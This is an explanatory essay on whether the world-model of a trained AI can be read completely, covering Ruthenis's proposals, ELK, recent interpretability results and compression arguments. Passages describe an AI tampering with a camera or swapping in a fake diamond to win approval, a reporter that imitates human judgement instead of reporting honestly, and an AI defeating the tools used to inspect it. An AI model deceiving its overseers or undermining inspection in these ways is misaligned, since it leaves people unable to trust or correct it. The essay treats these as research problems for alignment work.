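# Is Perfect Interpretability of an AI's World-Model a Realistic Research Target?

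## What it would mean to read a world-model completely

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained AI systems. Most people in the field want to understand as much of a system as they can. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, instead proposed understanding one part perfectly. That part is the world-model, which represents how the world is and how it changes, as distinct from the AI's goals and plans. He did not expect this to be easy, but he thought it was the easiest target that would be enough for robust alignment, meaning an AI that reliably pursues what people intend even when it is far more capable than they are. Whether the target is realistic depends a good deal on what "perfect" would require.

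### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation. An input, such as a sentence or a camera image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (for example, replacing anything negative with zero) and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers the network multiplies by are its parameters. They stay fixed once training ends, and the largest models have trillions of them. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is one of these computed numbers.

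Engineers set a network's parameters by training rather than by hand. They start with random values, give the network an example, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. One of its examples is a small network that learned to add numbers the way a clock does, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and drop the extra twelve, but the network used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

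Anyone who wants to know how a network works has to reverse-engineer it. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Breaking it up neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, an overlap known as superposition. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that each stand for one concept, such as "parcel" or "staircase". They also look for circuits, small parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation, such as working out whether a parcel fits through a door.

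### World-models, goals and habits

The idea of a world-model is older than the field of AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, 2025). Several fields now use the term in different ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 400 works and found that computer-vision researchers use it for video generators, while researchers who train agents by trial and error use it for learned rules of how an environment changes. The survey gives a useful core definition in which a world-model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and an agent chooses the action in view of some objective.

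A delivery robot in an office building with four floors and 60 rooms might have a world-model that includes a map of the building and facts about how things change: the side doors lock at six, the lift takes 40 seconds, and a parcel that falls down the stairs will probably break. Its goal is to deliver every parcel on the day it arrives. Its plan this morning is to take the lift to the third floor, stop at room 312 and come back through the post room. It also has habits, such as slowing down at corners and stopping when anything comes within half a metre. If the owners gave the robot the new goal of cleaning the floors, its map would still be just as accurate. Someone who had read the world-model completely would know where the robot's map puts room 312, but not whether the robot was about to go there.

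The line between a world-model and a set of habits is not always sharp. A habit like "turn left after the fire extinguisher" contains a fact about the building without placing it on a map, and a network with many such rules can behave as if it had a map. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions between any two points were nearly perfect, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A consistent street map would have let it find a way around.

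Even where there is a map, it need not look like one a person would draw. An ontology is the set of concepts that a mind or model uses to divide up the world. The building manager's ontology contains rooms, corridors and tenants. The robot's might contain thousands of ten-centimetre squares, each with a number for how long it takes to cross. No square would be labelled "corridor", but the map would still represent corridors as long strips of squares that take little time to cross.

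### Three tests for a complete reading

A complete reading of a world-model would have to cover everything in it and be understandable to people. It would also have to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the network actually computes and not a different process that gives similar outputs.

Any one of these requirements is easy to meet if one gives up the others. A printout of every parameter in the robot's network is complete and perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to find room 312. The architect's floor plan is easy to understand and may show every room, but it is not a faithful account of a robot that navigates by crossing times. If a crowd filled the lobby, the robot's shortest route would change while the floor plan stayed the same. A readable and accurate description of the third floor alone fails on coverage.

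Understanding is the hardest of the three to pin down. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks but concedes that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. A commenter on the post suggested it might mean that a person can answer any question about the system without handing the work to another system, or that a person can answer any particular question given plenty of time. The commenter thought both were unattainable. Even the second requires someone to have checked that no hidden structure elsewhere in the AI overturns the answer. Ruthenis's proposal seems to need only the second, since he wants people to be able to look up what an AI represents, edit it, and point the AI at particular concepts. That is less demanding than the first, but it does not relax the requirement for coverage at all.

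Researchers can already measure some of this. They can test an explanation of when a feature activates by replacing the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and seeing whether the model's performance drops. They can test a circuit by checking that it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. According to Gao, writing in December 2025, the strictest versions of such tests gave every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers worked with looser ones. When somebody reports having "understood" part of a model, they are therefore usually using a weaker standard than the three tests above. Gao argued that the field should value rigour more and should not give up on the goal.

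### What people often mean instead

Weaker standards than complete reading include finding a given fact when asked, naming most of the features, and predicting what the system will do on ordinary inputs. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals with it. Prediction on arbitrary inputs is very demanding, but the other practical goals may not be, so how much understanding the definition requires may depend on the goal.

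When researchers split a model's activations into features, there are normally some that nobody can name. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the activations with many features, only a few of them active at once. According to *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a research plan from Oxford, people cannot interpret or act on every feature this produces.

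The robot shows why the remainder matters. Suppose its world-model consists of 1,000 features and a team of researchers names 950 of them. They pose 200 questions of the form "where is room 214?" and find the right answer in the network every time. They then use their account to predict the robot's route on 500 ordinary delivery runs and get 495 right. This meets all three of the weaker standards. Of the 50 unnamed features, 47 track trivia such as the rattle of particular floor tiles. The other three together represent the fact that the loading bay camera keeps showing its last picture after a power cut. These three activate on about one run in 2,000. The chance that they stay inactive through all 500 test runs is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 78%, so the team will most likely never see them activate during these tests.

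This reading fails on coverage. The team has named 95% of the features, but that figure counts all features equally, regardless of their importance, and the building's staff use that camera to check deliveries.

### Pointing an AI at the world

The case for reading world-models also begins with the camera, because people care about parcels arriving but can only see and reward a picture of parcels arriving. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes this difficulty in general form. It argues that human values mostly concern things people infer rather than directly observe, such as trees, cars, and whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. The pointers problem is to identify what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's model of it corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model. "Tree" seems to correspond to something, because trees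 form a repeating pattern that even an alien could notice and use to make predictions. "Ghost" probably doesn't, so if an AI tried to make ghosts happy on somebody's behalf, there would be nothing in the world for it to act on.

Wentworth's main illustration is an AI that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the pictures. People rank a world low when the pictures include mass graves, but they miss killings that no picture shows, so the AI may learn that they prefer atrocities to go unreported. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead does not help much. They cannot work out all the consequences, their own models of the world contain errors, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Wentworth argues that if the AI adopts the human's model of the world,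 it will predict badly, but if it keeps its own, the things the human cares about may have no definition there.

A year later, the Alignment Research Center turned a closely related worry into a concrete puzzle. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence that leads to footage people like. Some of these sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that correctly predicts the footage after such tampering must in some way represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to report honestly what it represents, including facts that people cannot check.

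The natural approach is to add a question-answering part, called a reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. But two quite different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly. One translates from the AI's model into human terms. For example, the AI's model may have a separate entry for what is at each position (x, y, z), so the translator looks up the diamond's position and converts it to "inside the vault". The other reporter works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer, so it reports that the diamond is safe even when a clever theft has fooled the viewer. Penalising complexity does not reliably favour the translator either, because the translator needs a longer dictionary as the AI's model grows.

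*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) has since proved part of this. If the people or programs giving feedback make no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it, a training method that accepts any system with optimal performance may produce one that imitates the evaluators' judgement instead of reporting its own best guess. If the evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn, imitation is guaranteed. The first result proves that imitation is possible but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't address the gap between ontologies that worried Christiano and colleagues. It does establish that feedback on behaviour alone cannot make anyone certain that a system reports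 its own best guess, which is a reason to look inside the system.

A complete reading would solve both problems, and Ruthenis gives this as a main reason to want one. People could find the diamond itself in the AI's world-model and define the AI's goal in terms of it, whatever the camera shows. But ELK requires less than a complete reading. An honest answer to "is the camera showing what is really happening?" would be enough to reject a bad plan, even if people could not read most of the world-model.

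Ruthenis's optimism rests largely on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it fits into a summary much smaller than the thing itself, and that people's everyday concepts are roughly these summaries. It also holds that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn approximately the same summaries.

### Three positions and five questions

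Ruthenis holds that people can learn to read the world-model of a trained network completely. Others think that complete reading requires a world-model that people design to be readable, and one commenter on Ruthenis's post was already proposing to build such a model and then train a new AI that knows the world only through it. A third camp thinks that complete reading is out of reach and that researchers should aim for partial reading that helps with particular problems, which is close to the course that Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported for his team at Google DeepMind. The three camps part on five questions:

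1. Does a trained network contain one world-model, or only scattered rules that each hold a scrap of knowledge?
2. Would its concepts be ones that people have, or could learn?
3. Does the network store them in a form that researchers can decode?
4. Could anyone know that a reading had missed nothing?
5. Can a world-model be powerful and still be simple enough for people to understand?

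## The case that a trained network's world-model can be read completely

Ruthenis made his case in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* and in an earlier post, *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, which contains its most original step. Put as strongly as the two posts allow, the argument runs like this:

1. Good concepts are features of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. An AI's concepts will therefore be ones that people already have or would have reached by studying the same subject.
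2. When two complex, specialised systems work together, a stable format forms for the messages between them. An AI's planner and its habits all have to draw on the world-model, so the contents of the world-model share a format.
3. Anyone who works out a format can read everything written in it. Researchers can therefore decode the whole world-model together instead of one feature at a time.
4. An advanced AI has to revise its knowledge while it runs. It will therefore contain regular operations for adding, removing and combining concepts, and researchers can find those too.

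Conclusion: people can learn to read, and to edit, the whole world-model of a trained network.

Ruthenis assumes the hypothesis about concepts. He makes his own argument for the claim about messages, using an imaginary trade. His case for reading everything together relies on an analogy with computer programs, and his claim about editing is a prediction about AIs more advanced than any that existed when he wrote.

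A complete reading requires a very strong version of the hypothesis. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that even a fairly strong version covers only concepts that the world favours, that the AI has learned properly, and that people can grasp. Those conditions seem likely enough to hold for "tree" or "dog", but a complete reading requires them to hold for everything the AI represents.

### Why the contents would share a format

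Suppose a customer can pay with various packages of goods and an artist can make various sculptures. To place an order, the customer has to send a message that identifies exactly one sculpture, and the artist has to reply with a message that identifies exactly one package. If there are only a few of each, the two can number them, as long as "1" always means the same sculpture. If there are too many to list, the customer has to describe the sculpture by its parts, such as the number of figures, their heights and the expression on each face. "Expression on figure 1" then has to mean the same thing in every order. An outsider who worked out the rules could read any order, even one for a sculpture nobody had ever made.

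Ruthenis argues that two parts of a network with different jobs need a consistent format for exchanging information. For the part that plans to use the world-model's information about lifts, whatever represents "lift" has to affect the planner in the same way each time. A commenter on the earlier post added that if two parts already share a format, a third can probably learn it more easily than it can introduce its own, which would help the format spread.

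The argument for a common format depends heavily on which parts of the network use the world-model. In the 2023 post Ruthenis counts habits among the things that force a common format, but in the earlier post he expected each habit to connect to the world-model in its own way, which seems more plausible. A robot's habit of slowing down at the post room door needs only one fact about that door, in any format. The planner is therefore the main reason to expect a common format. A capable planner needs access to all the facts in the world-model, because nobody can tell in advance which ones a plan will depend on.

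Another commenter, who had spent five years reading the source code of the database program MySQL, doubted that optimisation produces clean boundaries at all. One function, which runs in the inner loop of almost every query, has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables after 20 years of tuning. The commenter suspected that training would likewise connect any part of a network directly to any internal number that proved useful, unless the design ruled this out. Someone replied that the programmers' own notes divide the function into five phases, and that each of its conditions uses only a handful of the variables. That is a fair defence of modularity in general, but Ruthenis needs more, because a function can have five recognisable phases that each pass results to the next in their own peculiar way.

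Another problem is that an interface regularises only the messages that cross it, not the contents behind it. Ruthenis relies on this himself when he expects habits to have regular inputs and outputs but incomprehensible insides. The same could be true of the world-model, unless everything in it has to be available to the planner. His second answer is that the world-model is itself an interface between the world and the rest of the AI, so all of it should have a consistent structure. This is closer to an analogy than an argument, because the customer and the artist arrive at a code by adjusting to each other, and the world does not adjust to anybody's model of it. The claim that the world gives world-models a regular structure therefore has to rest on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

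### Reading everything at once

Ruthenis compares three sets of unknown programs. If someone wrote them in Python, working out what they do takes time but is straightforward. If a random process altered machine code until it happened to behave usefully, every program has to be worked out from scratch. If someone wrote them all in a programming language that nobody has seen before, learning the language might be as hard as working out one of the random programs, but after that the programs are as easy to work out as the Python ones. Interpretability usually resembles working out the random programs, but Ruthenis thinks interpreting the world-model resembles working out the programs in the unknown language.

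A shared layout could save a lot of time. Suppose the delivery robot's building has 2,000 square metres of floor, or 200,000 ten-centimetre squares, and a researcher needs ten minutes to work out what the network stores about one square. Going through them one by one would take about 33,000 hours. If every square's entry has the same layout (position, floor, seconds to cross), the researcher could learn the layout from 30 squares in an afternoon and have a program list the others. But the layout wouldn't help the researcher find the fact that the loading bay camera freezes after a power cut, unless the network stores facts about cameras in the same way as facts about floors.

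Nobody has worked out the general format yet. Ruthenis's best suggestion in 2023 was Wentworth's speculation that a concept is a probability distribution over the constraints that hold for a thing. For a species of tree, these constraints would include the shapes its members can have and how they can spread across a landscape. Nearly three years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth wrote that his mathematics of natural latents, which makes the idea of a natural concept precise, reveals a lot about what information needs to be passed around but much less about how to represent it. He considered the question of how a trained network ends up storing patterns in the world "much more wide open" than the theory of the patterns themselves.

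Ruthenis expected the work to have two parts. He compared the first, learning how networks encode information, to breaking a cipher, and the second, understanding a world-model's contents, to translating a foreign language. The hypothesis about concepts helps only with the second.

### A shared format in a current model

*A global workspace in language models*, published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, reports something that looks a good deal like the shared format Ruthenis predicted. For each word in the vocabulary of the language model Claude, the researchers found the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. They then gave Claude prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and each time replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the network had kept a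 separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this edit would have changed at most one answer. In some parts of the network, these patterns also have about a hundred times as many components reading from or writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports 192 such swaps on countries, months, animals and number words. In 76 of them, the answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice, and doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101. Swaps worked best on countries and poorly on number words. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present. Either the model handles small numbers somewhere else, or its patterns for them don't match the ones the method finds.

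The researchers measured how activations affect later output across 1,000 prompts and averaged the results into one table of numbers for each layer. The table turns any activation in that layer into a ranked list of words, so they did not have to label the patterns one at a time. This is the best existing example of what Ruthenis meant by decoding a format once.

The method still falls well short of a complete reading. About 25 of the patterns are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The method also finds only concepts that match a single token (a word or part of one). Some of what it misses may not matter, because the features outside the shared patterns mostly handle grammar and bookkeeping.

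The researchers' test with a Spanish passage is harder to explain away. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude answered questions about the text. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. The network must therefore have held the fact that the passage was Spanish in at least one other form, which the edit did not change. One would expect this if an interface only regularises what crosses it. Ruthenis could reply that a unified world-model may only become useful in more capable systems, as he suggested in 2023, but then the evidence from Claude gives his argument little support either.

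The swap is also the closest anyone has come to the editing that Ruthenis hoped for. But the researchers made the change from outside, one prompt at a time, and didn't alter the parameters, so it doesn't show that Claude has its own operations for revising what it knows. Ruthenis wanted such operations partly because they would address the worry that an AI might store what it learned in training differently from what it works out later, while running. Because the same planner has to use both, he expected little difference between them until an AI began to redesign itself.

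Other researchers neither work feature by feature nor look for a format. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer any question, in ordinary language, about a model's activations. In one test, they had to extract a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never state. In another, they had to discover that extra training had made a model misaligned, although they had never seen activations from a model with such extra training. Their answers could be very useful, but they don't show how the network stores the fact. The method also brings back the difficulty with reporters in the diamond puzzle, since a good record on questions people can check does not guarantee honest answers to the rest.

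### Why the world-model and not goals, habits or plans

The interface argument also explains why Ruthenis singled out the world-model. Each habit takes input from the world-model and sends output to whatever settles conflicts between habits, but nothing pushes habits to resemble each other internally. He expects the same of the goals a network picks up in training. Researchers could still understand them, but only one by one, like the programs made from random machine code.

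Plans fall in between. An AI that works on something for weeks has to return to its own plans, so their format should stay stable over time. But Ruthenis saw less reason for an AI's plans to resemble a person's, or even another AI's, and he thought the format might be far more complicated. He called it "unduly optimistic" to think that plans might use the same format as the world-model, so that learning to read one would mean learning to read the other.

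There is now a little evidence that a network's plans can be read too. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night" to complete as a couplet, the pattern for "fight" was active before Claude had written any of the second line, which ended "the coming fight". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended "the morning light" instead, so the planned word affected the words before it. The plan used the same kind of patterns that represent countries and animals, but it was only one line long, and longer plans may look quite different.

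### The part that may resist reading

Ruthenis thinks the term "world-model" covers two things: a store of concepts and facts, such as what a tree is or how many people are in the room, and a simulation engine, which runs a particular situation forward, as when a person imagines walking through a forest. Most of his arguments apply only to the store. Running a simulation may trigger the AI's habits with imaginary inputs, so those habits alone may determine how the simulation moves from one state to the next. The engine may also use sensory information in a different format from the rest of the world-model. Ruthenis thinks researchers would at least be able to see which concepts a simulation activated, and how strongly. He labels this whole part of the post informal speculation.

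This concession is bigger than it looks, because some of what an AI knows about how the world changes may exist only in the engine. The robot's store might hold the fact that parcels break when they fall downstairs, while its knowledge of how a particular parcel would fall off a particular trolley appears only when the engine simulates the scene. Ruthenis gives a similar human example. Someone who imagines a dark forest in detail may notice that they expect something to jump out, though they would never have found that expectation among the facts they can state.

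Even the store would not contain everything in finished form. Ruthenis describes world-models as lazy in the programmer's sense, meaning they hold compressed summaries and work out the details on demand. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, a moving shape called a glider travels in a straight line through empty space, so its direction and speed are all that needs storing. If it comes near other live cells, predicting what happens requires tracking the individual cells. A reader of the store would find the summary and the rules, but would still have to run the simulation to learn what happens next.

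### What a complete reading would be for

Ruthenis's title says that world-model interpretability is all we need. A commenter objected that two agents with the same ontology and different purposes will behave differently, just as the delivery robot and the cleaning robot do with the same map. Ruthenis replied that he had never claimed otherwise, since a person can know what a paperclip is without wanting to fill the world with paperclips. People would read the world-model to find the concepts they care about, then use them to give an AI its goal.

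He describes several ways to do that:

- **Correct the existing AI.** As with the diamond, trainers could reward the robot according to where its world-model places the parcel. They would have to find the target in the AI's mind, but might not have to find the process that pursues it.
- **Keep the world-model and discard the rest.** People could then train a new policy on it, meaning a new way of choosing actions, without the goals that the old one had picked up. If they understood planning well enough, they could write the planner by hand. Ruthenis suspects that general-purpose planning is fairly simple once the knowledge is in place.
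- **Consult the world-model directly.** With no policy attached, it could not learn anything further and would stay at the level it had reached when people extracted it. Researchers could still study it for ideas, including ideas about alignment.

The reply answers the objection, but it shifts much of the difficulty to steps other than reading the world-model. Correcting an existing AI requires a training method that reliably changes its goals, and such training could also change the representation that the trainers are measuring. A commenter who favoured training a new policy thought that correcting the old AI looked "much more hopeless". Extraction avoids that problem but needs a world-model that can be separated cleanly from the rest of the network. Ruthenis had already listed training setups that produce only a world-model as a research direction, and by September 2025, in *Research Agenda*,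 he was proposing to build a world-model on its own.

People also have to find something in the world-model worth aiming the AI at. Ruthenis doubted that human values are coherent enough to appear there as one definite concept. He had more hope for the process by which people work out their values, or for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. He was almost certain that an AI could be made to interpret instructions as the speaker meant them, since people who could translate between its concepts and human ones could build that translation into it. He also called this option potentially dangerous, because such an AI would serve whoever gave the orders.

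Commenters disagreed about which human concepts a world-model would contain. One was very optimistic about finding the concept of a chair in it and very pessimistic about finding human values. Another expected several rough versions of the same human concept, with training determining which ones the AI learned. If so, researchers who read a finished network perfectly might still find no good target in it.

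A very self-aware AI would have a model of its own mind, and people who read that model would have something like a manual for the rest of the system. Ruthenis warned against relying on this, because an AI whose self-model was accurate enough to be useful would probably also be capable enough to defeat the tools used to read it. Any period when the self-model was useful and the tools still worked might be too short for anyone to notice.

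### What has to be true

Ruthenis argues for some of the following conditions and takes others for granted. Complete reading of a trained network, and its use for alignment, need all of them:

1. The network has a world-model that is distinct from its habits, and not a large number of fragments that each serve one habit.
2. People have the concepts in it or could learn them, including the obscure ones.
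3. All of its contents share a format that researchers can work out. This has to include facts that the planner never uses and whatever the AI knows only by running a simulation.
4. The format stays the same while the AI learns new things and revises old ones.
5. Researchers can confirm that nothing important lies outside the format.
6. The decoded world-model is simple enough for people to understand, even when the AI is very capable.
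7. People finish reading it before the AI is able to interfere with their tools.
8. It contains a concept close enough to what people want, and they have a reliable way to make an AI pursue that concept.

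## The case for building a readable world-model instead

In September 2025, Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* proposed devising a process that turns data into a world-model written in symbols, instead of deciphering a trained network. People could follow this world-model much as they follow a computer program. Two of the three tests for a complete reading would then be easy to pass. A reading of a network can misdescribe the network or leave parts of it out, but if the readable program is itself the world-model, there is no separate network to describe. Nobody knows yet whether anyone can devise the process, or whether people could understand a program that large.

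Ruthenis also changed the purpose of the work. In 2023 he wanted to read an AI's world-model so that people could give the AI the right goal. By 2025 he doubted that the field would solve alignment in time, because too much of the research has to happen in sequence and too few people can do it. Under his new plan, there would be no AI agent, and people would consult the world-model for knowledge that would help them solve this problem, such as a general method for reading neural networks, a way to raise human intelligence, or a solution to alignment itself. The model would have to be powerful enough to yield such knowledge, safe to use, and organised from the top down so that a reader could find one fact without going through the rest. He thought a small group of researchers, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort, could build it in three to five years.

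### People already read their own world-models

Ruthenis expects critics to object that advanced world-models are inherently messy, and he offers the human world-model as a counterexample. People can call up a concept like "tree" or "government", know what they mean by it, and reason with it. Their working memory holds only a few items, but they manage by understanding complicated things in chunks, such as a body as organs, organs as tissues, and tissues as cells. They can also reason from the large scale to the small. To predict how a trade dispute will affect a friend's job, they can think about the economy, then the friend's employer, then the job, and ignore every other company. Ruthenis infers that the world itself can be understood in steps, each of which is simple after the earlier ones.

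People don't understand all of their own world-models, though. Native speakers follow grammar rules they can't state. Ruthenis allows in a footnote that some parts may be accessible only to intuition, and thinks a model as readable as people's own would be "symbolic enough". A commenter replied that the success of science proves less than it seems to, because science can accumulate only through steps that people can explain to each other, while the steps inside one researcher's head are often opaque. The commenter's wild guess was that if people understood a future GPT-10's world-model only as well as they understand their own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6.

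The human case shows that a large readable structure can exist. But that structure depends on a lot of machinery that the person can't read, such as whatever recognises a face, and nobody knows how well the readable part would work without it.

### Why compression might produce layers

Ruthenis proposes using compression to find such layers without anyone having to define "readable". The shortest lossless description of some data would never store the same information twice, so anything that many details have in common would move up into a single higher-level entry.

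A two-part code makes this precise. The total length of a description is

L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D | M) is the length of whatever else one needs to recover the data exactly, given the model. Suppose a sensor records every hour for a year whether a side door of the robot's building is locked, which makes 8,760 readings of one bit each. The door is open from seven in the morning until six in the evening, except on ten public holidays, when it stays locked for all eleven of those hours. On ten other occasions somebody props it open at night. It takes 14 bits to pick out one hour of the year, and a character of program code takes 8 bits.

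| Model | Bits for the model | Readings it gets wrong | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (list every reading) | 0 | – | 8,760 | 8,760 |
| Open from seven to six | 240 | 120 | 1,680 | 1,920 |
| Open from seven to six, locked on holidays | 480 | 10 | 140 | 620 |
| The same, with the ten odd nights written into the rule | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

The rule a caretaker would give has the shortest total length. Writing the odd nights into the model doesn't shorten the total, because each one still takes 14 bits and the rule needs extra code to handle them.

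Now suppose the company has 40 such doors, each with its own ten odd nights. Describing them separately takes 40 × 620 = 24,800 bits. Stating the rule once, as a fact about the company, and listing only the odd nights for each door takes about 6,100. In general, describing two things together takes as many bits as describing them separately, minus the information they share: H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X;Y).

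A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World Models, Part 4*, where Ruthenis defends this argument, pointed out that it fails if the lowest-level laws are very simple. In the Game of Life, for example, a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells passes through ten billion cell states in 10,000 steps, but a million bits for the starting grid and a few lines of code for the rules reproduce all of them. That description doesn't include gliders, and adding them would only make it longer. Physics might work the same way, with simple laws and a starting state that together generate everything else.

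Ruthenis conceded the point and offered the commenter $20 from money set aside for people who found flaws in the agenda. He then tried to repair the argument, though he called his reasoning "pretty raw". If the starting state consists of infinitely precise numbers, a longer history depends on ever more of their decimal places, and it might take less information to specify those digits by describing the stars and animals they lead to than by listing them.

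The commenter also suggested counting memory as well as length, which seems like a better fix. A simulation of every particle is short to write down but impossible to run, so a compressor with realistic memory limits has to describe the world in terms of larger things like stars and animals. But then the layers it finds depend partly on those limits, not only on which description is shortest.

### Concepts that people don't have yet

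Ruthenis counts the bits in a language that people know, such as Python. If Python were clumsy for describing the world, the compressor would first define a better language and then write the world-model in that. The better language might be quite alien to people. But its definitions count towards the total length, so the compressor would use the shortest definitions it could build from Python, and Ruthenis expects those to consist of short steps that a person could follow. A definition in the form of a neural network would be long, because the compressor would have to list every parameter.

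To read such a model, a person would pick any entry, trace the terms in its definition back to plain Python, and then work forwards, learning new terms on the way. Ruthenis compares this to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook, which he considers far easier than inventing the physics.

The network that adds numbers on a clock face is a good test of the idea. Its Fourier method written in Python would be symbolic but much harder to follow than "add the numbers and drop the extra twelve". The ordinary method is also much shorter, so choosing the shorter program would favour the one people understand.

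Short programs are not always readable, however. In "code golf" contests, programmers try to solve a problem in as few characters as possible, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of this and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it. The argument also assumes that the world breaks down into short definitions. Where it doesn't, the shortest description would include a large table of numbers as unreadable as a neural network.

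### What translation would cost

Ruthenis also argues that translating into a readable language would add only a fixed cost, however big the world-model is. He appeals to a fact about general-purpose programming languages that underlies the invariance theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program in language U that produces x. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

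K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, written in U and c bits long, that can run programs written in V. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that produces x and is c bits longer. The value of c depends on the two languages but not on x. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits and the V program takes a billion, the U program is 0.01% longer.

Ruthenis concludes that a readable model would need only a constant amount of extra computation, but this does not follow from the theorem, which limits only how long the translated program has to be. Running a program through an interpreter slows down each step, so the extra time grows with the length of the run.

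The theorem also gives no way to find the shortest program, and no algorithm can do that for every x. A commenter raised this, and Ruthenis replied that such impossibility results concern arbitrary objects, while the world has a particular structure that a compressor can exploit. He gives the same answer to Shane Legg's theorem that very capable predictors must themselves be complex. This is reasonable, since file compressors work well without solving the general problem. But the difficulty of finding a short program then depends on how easily a search can exploit the world's structure, which the theorem doesn't cover.

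For a reader, the worst gap in the proof is that its translation leaves the original program unchanged. If V is the language of neural networks, the translated program is an interpreter, written in a few lines of matrix multiplication, followed by trillions of parameters. This is a Python version of the printout that nobody could use to find room 312. Ruthenis can answer that a compressor would reject such a program because a shorter one exists, but then the conclusion rests entirely on the compression argument.

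Another reason Ruthenis expects the computing needed to be manageable is that human brains build readable world-models without enormous amounts of it. Brains don't do this by searching through symbolic descriptions, and he doesn't suggest that an artificial process should either. He thinks earlier attempts to learn symbolic models failed because symbolic structures are hard to search, and researchers who keep adjusting them to make the search easier end up with something close to a neural network. His process could use any method as long as its output was symbolic.

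### Three unsolved problems

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. In *abstraction-learning*, someone supplies a set of low-level variables and the process has to find the higher-level concepts behind them. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* gives a method:

1. Take every possible group of variables and work out what information all its members share.
2. Remove from each group's share anything that a larger group containing it also shares.
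3. Delete the groups that have nothing left, and link each remaining group to the larger ones above it.

Applied to a toy shop's stock, this would produce an entry for "product", one for "toy" below it, and entries for "car" and "construction toy" below "toy", with a LEGO car linked to both.

Some information is in a whole but not in any of its parts. In a corridor with a light switch at each end, the light is on when the switches are in different positions, so you can't tell anything about the light from one switch alone. Ruthenis's method gives the light its own entry, but the description then takes three bits when the two bits for the switches would be enough, so it is no longer the shortest. He calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience" and suspects there is a simple way around it.

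The number of groups is another obstacle, since 30 variables can form more than a billion. Ruthenis expects a practical version to use shortcuts for choosing which groups to try. The branch of information theory closest to his method also has no agreed way to measure the information that many variables share, and a commenter cited a recent result that seems to rule out a fully general one. Ruthenis describes the theory of abstraction-learning as well developed and the problem as highly tractable, which seems optimistic while the definitions are still unsettled.

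He calls the second problem *truesight*. A glider moves across the grid, so the process has to recognise it as the same object even though it occupies different cells. Similarly, the same patch of a newspaper's front page refers to different events every day. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* suggests using what the process has already learned to guess which ways of looking at the data are likely to help, then trying them until something familiar appears. Ruthenis believes he understands this problem conceptually, but he has not formalised it mathematically.

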